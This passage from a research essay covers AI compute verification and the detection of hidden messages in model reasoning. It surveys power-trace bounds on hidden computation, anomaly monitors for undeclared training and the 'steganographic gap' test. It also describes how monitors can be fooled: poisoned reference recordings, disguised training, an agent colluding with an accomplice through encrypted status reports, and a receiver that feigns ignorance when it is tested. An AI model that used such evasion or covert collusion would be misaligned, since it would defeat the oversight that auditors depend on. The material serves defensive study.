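$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t).$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each operation takes, and $P_0$ is overhead, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The meter shows only $P$. Suppose it reads 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. Both workloads produce the same trace, though one does twice as much computation.

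The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1:

$$r = \alpha\,\frac{C}{N_{\text{op}}}\,V^2.$$

The operator controls $\alpha$, $C/N_{\text{op}}$ and $V$. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of circuits that switch. It depends on the data, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers. $C/N_{\text{op}}$ is the electrical capacitance per operation, which depends mostly on the number format because longer numbers need more circuitry. $V$ is the voltage.

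On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, by a factor of 1.88 with the data, and by only 4% with where the chip kept the data. The researchers couldn't control the voltage, but estimate that it adds a factor of about 1.5. Across all the combinations they measured, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules.

### The largest hidden computation

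Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period using the declared number format. They assume a perfect meter and an auditor who knows that the declared work ran in the declared format.

An honest operator might spend anything from $r_{\text{lo}}$ to $r_{\text{hi}}$ on each declared operation, so the auditor has to accept a total at the top of this range. If the declared work actually costs less, the difference can pay for hidden work. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share $h$ of the chip's capacity, these two limits give

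$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}})}{r_{\text{hid}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,F_{\max}},\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right].$$

In this formula, $r_{\text{hid}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation can use, $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty about the overhead, $F_{\max}$ is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the chip can run in the hidden work's format than in the declared one.

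For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the researchers measured energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. The chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. The most work can be hidden when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The energy limit on hidden work is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16 times the chip's top 16-bit speed, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also about 1.16.

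The auditor therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that define the capacity.

This bound may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all reach their most convenient values at once. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one used less energy for it and used the energy saved to do hidden work. The energy totals passed the auditor's test with hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity. The declared work in that run used only 0.216 of capacity, so the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work. The worst case for this chip and this kind of auditor is between 0.41 and 1.16.

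### Narrowing the range

An auditor who knows more than the total energy and the declared format can do much better. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Replay shows how much energy the declared work needs, at a known clock speed and with known data placement | 0.34 |
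| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout, which narrows the range of possible overheads | 0.059 |

Replay helps because the auditor can measure how much energy the declared work uses instead of allowing for the whole range. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the auditor's measurement matches the operator's chip to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on four chips of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers haven't tested different chip models. The auditor also needs to know the clock speed, because it determines the voltage, and there is no deployable way to check it yet. Without that check, β stays at about 1 even with replay.

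The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. Operations in part of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules each in the experiments, five times as much, so the same spare energy can power only a fifth as many. But the researchers measured only two configurations, and other useful work could use less energy.

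Even if 0.059 held for each of 10,000 chips, the auditor couldn't exclude hidden work equal to the full output of 590 of them. The researchers have not derived a bound for a whole data centre, where the operator can also choose how to spread the work over the chips. They measured energy with the chip's own counter, which they used as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the cable would also measure the energy used for power conversion and cooling, making the overhead less certain and β larger.

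Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that even accurate totals of computation wouldn't be enough, because they reveal little about which models ran or what they did. Cankaya's design records the data that passes between machines and replays random samples of the work. The auditor can then simulate how busy the declared work should have kept the chips and compare the result with how much they produced.

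### Recognising declared work by its pattern

The pattern of power use over time can also help identify the work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five-second traces. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model (inference) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models not in its training data. Training is recognisable because it regularly pauses to update the model's weights, and these updates load the chip differently from the calculations before them. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples, and when training was disguised in one unfamiliar way, it detected only between 48% and 88% of the traces until the researchers added a rule for detecting the weight updates.

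Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of this work, using 25 features of each five-second window. The model splits the data at random until each window is separated from the others. Windows that take few splits to separate are unlike the rest, so they get a high score. Kimpson then used a second set of recordings to set a threshold that about 5% of declared windows would exceed.

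The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive scores exceeded the threshold. On the test day, short episodes of training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, which lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Of these, 47 were easy to count as detected because they began while an alarm was already on. The median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds. Another four episodes didn't count because the recording cut them short.

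The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and generated tokens for less than half an hour. Half an hour is too short to establish a low false alarm rate during normal use, and the data are compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

An alarm means only that the work didn't resemble what was declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, such as repeatedly multiplying large matrices, and it also went off during training that discarded every update.

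### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends on recordings made on the operator's own chip. Kimpson found that flawed recordings can cause either constant alarms or none at all. When both sets of recordings contained only token generation, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so the auditor would soon notice the mistake.

Adding idle recordings to the second set, which determines the threshold, stopped these alarms, but the monitor then missed all 188 episodes. The model hadn't learned idle periods, so they scored high and raised the threshold. Because the monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, it looked the same to the auditor as a working monitor.

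An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training a model during the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor no longer detected the hidden training that most resembled declared work. It still flagged more than 99% of windows of undisguised training, so an auditor who tested it with an obvious example would have wrongly concluded that it worked. When training made up 7% of the recordings used to fit the monitor's own model, the monitor completely missed a later run of ordinary training.

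Kimpson recommends that the auditor witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The recordings should also span several days, because a monitor that used a short reference from one day flagged 29% of token generation on other days. As with model internals, the auditor needs a trustworthy example of normal behaviour to interpret any departure from it.

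### Quantity and pattern

The monitor can succeed even though the bound on hidden computation is weak. β depends only on total energy, and it allows the operator to choose everything the auditor can't see. Kimpson and colleagues point out that if the energy per operation and the overhead could vary freely within their ranges, the shape of the trace would give no further information about total computation. Real chips can't vary that freely, and training and inference load them in different patterns over time.

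Kimpson's monitor uses these rhythms and ignores the strength of the current, so it can recognise unfamiliar work but can't estimate how much of it ran. The operator in the study also used fixed disguises and did not adapt them to the monitor. The perfect detection record is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch an operator who adapts, whereas the bound on β is meant to hold against any operator.

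In a data centre, each training step alternates between heavy computing and communication, so power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but an operator who used it needed 93% more computation to train a small model equally well. These figures come from simulated power traces, and the researchers haven't yet tested the detector on a real data centre.

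A monitor that recognises patterns can also miss extra work of a permitted kind. If an operator declared 1,000 requests and served 1,500, the extra 500 would involve the same prompt processing and token generation that the monitor had learned to accept, so only a check on quantity could reveal them.

### A few extra steps inside one answer

Hidden reasoning by a single agent is extra work of this kind. The 20 hidden tokens in the timing example would take 0.4 seconds of a five-second window and look like ordinary token generation. The current and power studies tested these meters on whole workloads, such as training or serving a model, not on a few extra steps within an answer.

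Energy totals are also too coarse to account for all the computation. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token. Even with β at 0.059, an A100 could do about 18 trillion hidden operations per second, enough arithmetic for more than 1,000 tokens. The real number would be lower because fetching the model's weights from memory also takes time and energy, but 20 tokens would still be far below the limit.

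On a shared server, the auditor would also have to separate the power used for one user's answer from the power used for everyone else's. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) includes measurements of a Llama model on a single chip, in which power rose when requests arrived and fell when they finished. The paper thus links the power at any moment to all the requests in progress, so the effect of a small change in one answer is easily lost among the others.

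An auditor can take much finer physical measurements when close to a small device. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a magnetic probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a model with 1 billion parameters. Their trace shows one large block of activity for reading the prompt, then a separate block for each further token. They also identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 known words the model was generating. An auditor with such a trace could probably count hidden tokens. But the device handled one request at a time at a fixed clock speed, and the researchers knew where in the reply the word would appear.

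Counting tokens still wouldn't expose the agent that uses an encrypted message to choose the wording of its status reports, because this adds no tokens.

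## Can a hidden message be detected through its effects?

The encrypted message in the status reports is useless unless the accomplice acts on it. Suppose each report helps the accomplice predict which of four equally likely suppliers will win a contract. Identifying the winner takes exactly two bits. Someone who reads the report without the key can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. The accomplice is always right after B or C and right half the time after A, for an average of 75%. Over 20 contracts, the accomplice averages 15 correct predictions. Someone guessing would get at least 15 right about four times in a million, so an auditor who saw the predictions would have strong evidence of a leak.

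### Comparing a receiver with a sentinel

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure a hidden message's effects. A sender writes a text that a receiver may know how to decode. The auditor adds a sentinel, a trusted agent that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. The auditor then picks a task with known answers and measures how well the receiver and the sentinel each do it with and without the text.

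A text's usable information, a term from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), is how much better an agent with limited abilities can predict something with the text than without it. An encrypted letter may determine its contents in principle, but it has no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it, because it doesn't help that reader predict them. Anwar and colleagues extend the measure from predictions to any score, such as accuracy on a task.

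Let $U(Z)$ be the best average score that an agent can reach with text $Z$, and $U(\varnothing)$ the best it can reach without. The usable information is

$$I = U(Z) - U(\varnothing),$$

and the steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

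The normalised gap $\tilde\Delta$ is the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel does not get. If a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%, the gains are 30 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 25 points. The normalised gap is 25/30, or about 0.83. In the contract example, the accomplice gains 50 points and a sentinel gains nothing, so the normalised gap is 1.

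This measure is attractive for reasoning traces because it needs no examples of innocent text, and an auditor of traces usually has none. It depends on how useful the hidden content is, so one bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap, while a long message irrelevant to the task produces none.

### Why the impossibility proof still holds

The proof covers only the reports, but this auditor also sees the accomplice's predictions and knows which supplier won. By the chain rule, all three together can provide evidence even when the reports alone provide none. If the auditor flags the agent whenever the accomplice's prediction is right, the detection rate after a single report is 75% and the false alarm rate is 25%.

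The sentinel's predictions alone could not reveal whether the report carries a message, because the sentinel works only from the report and is right a quarter of the time either way. The accomplice's predictions also depend on the key. The auditor can't extract the key from the report, but doesn't need to know it as long as the accomplice uses it.

Anwar and colleagues show that the classical theory is a special case of their measure. Let the task be to decide whether a text comes from the reference distribution $P$ or from the sender's distribution $Q$, with both equally likely, and assume that the receiver always knows. Without the text, everyone is right half the time. With it, the receiver gains 1/2, and the best possible sentinel gains $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The normalised gap is therefore

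$$\tilde\Delta = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For the agent that overuses C, this is 0.75 with one report. For an exact match it is 1, the maximum, because the text then gives the sentinel no information.

### Ciphers, code words and loan summaries

The experiments used codes that visibly change the text. None used an exact match, so the claim that the gap can expose an exactly matching message rests on the argument above. The researchers mostly planted the codes or trained models to use them, because current models have little skill at hidden reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, likewise found that models learn to hide a given message much more easily than to hide reasoning they rely on.

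In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The same model then acted as the receiver and had to answer immediately. Its accuracy rose from about 32% without the reasoning to 91% with it. The sentinel got a version of the reasoning with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers first had the model spell out all the numbers.

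| Sentinel | Words in cipher | Accuracy without the reasoning | Accuracy with it | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | None | 32.3% | 91.7% | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| Same model | Half | 32.4% | 67.3% | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| Same model | All | 32.2% | 27.6% | 59.2 | 1.00 |
| Smaller Qwen model | None | 14.8% | 92.7% | −19.1 | −0.32 |
| Smaller Qwen model | Half | 14.9% | 49.0% | 24.6 | 0.42 |
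| Smaller Qwen model | All | 14.7% | 14.3% | 58.9 | 1.00 |

When a sentinel did worse with the cipher than with no text, the researchers counted its gain as zero, because the sentinel could have ignored the text.

The second experiment came closer to real hidden reasoning, because the models wrote the coded text themselves. The researchers trained small models to track a series of coin flips. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another also used "East" for heads and "West" for tails. With the four-word model as receiver and a model that had learned no code words as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned "Sun" and "Moon". The researchers then trained a paraphraser to rewrite the coded reasoning so that the sentinel could use it too. The sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 to 48 points, the receiver's gain stayed at 51, and the normalised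 gap fell to 0.06.

In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem while planting a backdoor triggered by a secret input. The auditing task was to find that input from the enciphered reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model succeeded 87% of the time, ordinary GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-5 30%. The normalised gap was 0.10 with GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5.

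After 6,000 examples, the fine-tuned model's own success had dropped to 24%, and its gap with GPT-5 had shrunk from 56 to 24 percentage points. The normalised gap had still reached 1, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss both declines and might conclude that the message was better hidden.

The researchers also planted six codes in summaries of loan applications. In these data, the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, while finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The summaries never mentioned nationality, but conveyed it through, for example, capital letters in headings, a choice between "employment" and "job", or a favourable or unfavourable view of the applicant's education. Models trained on each code always made the correct decision. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time, and all six codes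 produced a gap of at least 27 points.

In another test based on effects, Anthropic paraphrased a model's reasoning and checked whether a second model learned as much from the paraphrases as from the originals. If the second model does learn as much, the original wording probably carried nothing important. Anwar and colleagues tried the paraphrasing step on their six codes. A gentle paraphraser fully removed only one. An aggressive paraphraser disrupted the four codes based on formatting or word choice but barely affected the two based on meaning, and it distorted the content of 16% of the summaries. The test can therefore miss a code that survives paraphrasing, or raise a false alarm if the paraphraser loses some of the real reasoning.

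### Is the sentinel really comparable?

A positive gap shows that the text contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel can't, but not that anyone hid it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that is slightly higher when the answer is "yes". A receiver that knows which cutoff to use is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that can only answer "yes" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, although the text contains no hidden message.

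The smaller Qwen model, by contrast, was so bad at mathematics that plain reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver, which made its gap negative. A small hidden advantage for the receiver would go unnoticed with a sentinel like that.

Even a sentinel of the right size can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. GPT-5 often returned empty replies to enciphered text, perhaps because of its safety training, and these account for part of its large gaps. In the loan experiment with coded headings, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were longer and more hesitant than those it had learned from. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

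The definition uses the best score each agent could reach, but an auditor can measure only the scores they reach with particular prompts. Underestimating the sentinel creates false alarms, and underestimating the receiver hides real messages. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels. If the gap persists even with very capable ones, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it.

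Agents can use shared experience in place of a key, so the sentinel must lack that experience too. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that agents could learn to read secrets in a partner's harmless-looking messages, while a receiver without their shared history did about as well as guessing.

A code that everyone can read produces no gap. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write warmly about applicants from one country and coldly about those from another. The sentinel made decisions from these summaries as accurately as the receiver did, because any capable model can recognise tone. The absence of a gap therefore shows that the receiver has no special access to any bias in a summary, but not that the summary is unbiased.

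### Messages for another task, place or time

The auditor also has to choose a task for which the message is useful. When the researchers left digits unchanged, the Rot13 cipher produced almost no gap on the mathematics problems. The sentinel got 90.0% right and the receiver 90.6%, because the numbers were enough to work out the answer. The researchers had also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts. When the task was to detect these remarks, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%.

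If the status reports carried a password instead of the name of a supplier, the accomplice would predict contracts no better than anyone else. Anwar and colleagues prove that any finite list of auditing tasks has this weakness. A sender with a suitable key can hide a message that produces no gap on any listed task but a positive gap on some other task. Adding tasks still helps, because each one exposes the messages that would improve performance on it, leaving the sender only messages that are useless for everything on the list.

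A hidden message can also be useless to its receiver in a laboratory test but useful outside it. Suppose a hidden bit tells the accomplice which of two suppliers will win, but the agent reverses the bit whenever the last digit of the previous day's share price was odd. An accomplice who decrypts the bit will be right only half the time without the share price, but always right with it. Anwar and colleagues prove that an effect can disappear in this way whenever the test leaves out something the receiver can look up in real use, which could be almost anything for an agent with web access.

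If the receiver stores the message and acts on it months later, a test that ends today measures no effect. The auditor could ask about the contract now, but only if they already suspect the message is about contracts.

A model that reads its own reasoning is both sender and receiver, so its developer can test it in either role. In other cases, the auditor has no access to the receiver. For example, the smuggler who shares a key with the customs agent won't agree to be tested. If the police identify the smuggler later, investigators can check which of the smuggler's containers the agent inspected. If the agent inspected none of a long enough series of containers, that would be strong evidence of collusion, but it would come only after the harm was done.

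### A receiver that hides what it knows

A receiver that recognises the test can answer as though it couldn't decode the message. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than ordinary underperformance, because ignoring the text completely would look suspicious. The receiver would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels.

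This is a good argument when the text also contains a lot of open information, as a reasoning trace does. It's much weaker for the status reports. Without knowing anything about the sentinel, the accomplice can leave the key unused, read the report as an honest person would, and guess. The reports and predictions then have the same joint distribution as they would with a faithful agent, so the impossibility proof also applies to the two together. But the accomplice profits only by using the key at other times, and so must be able to tell a test from a real contract.
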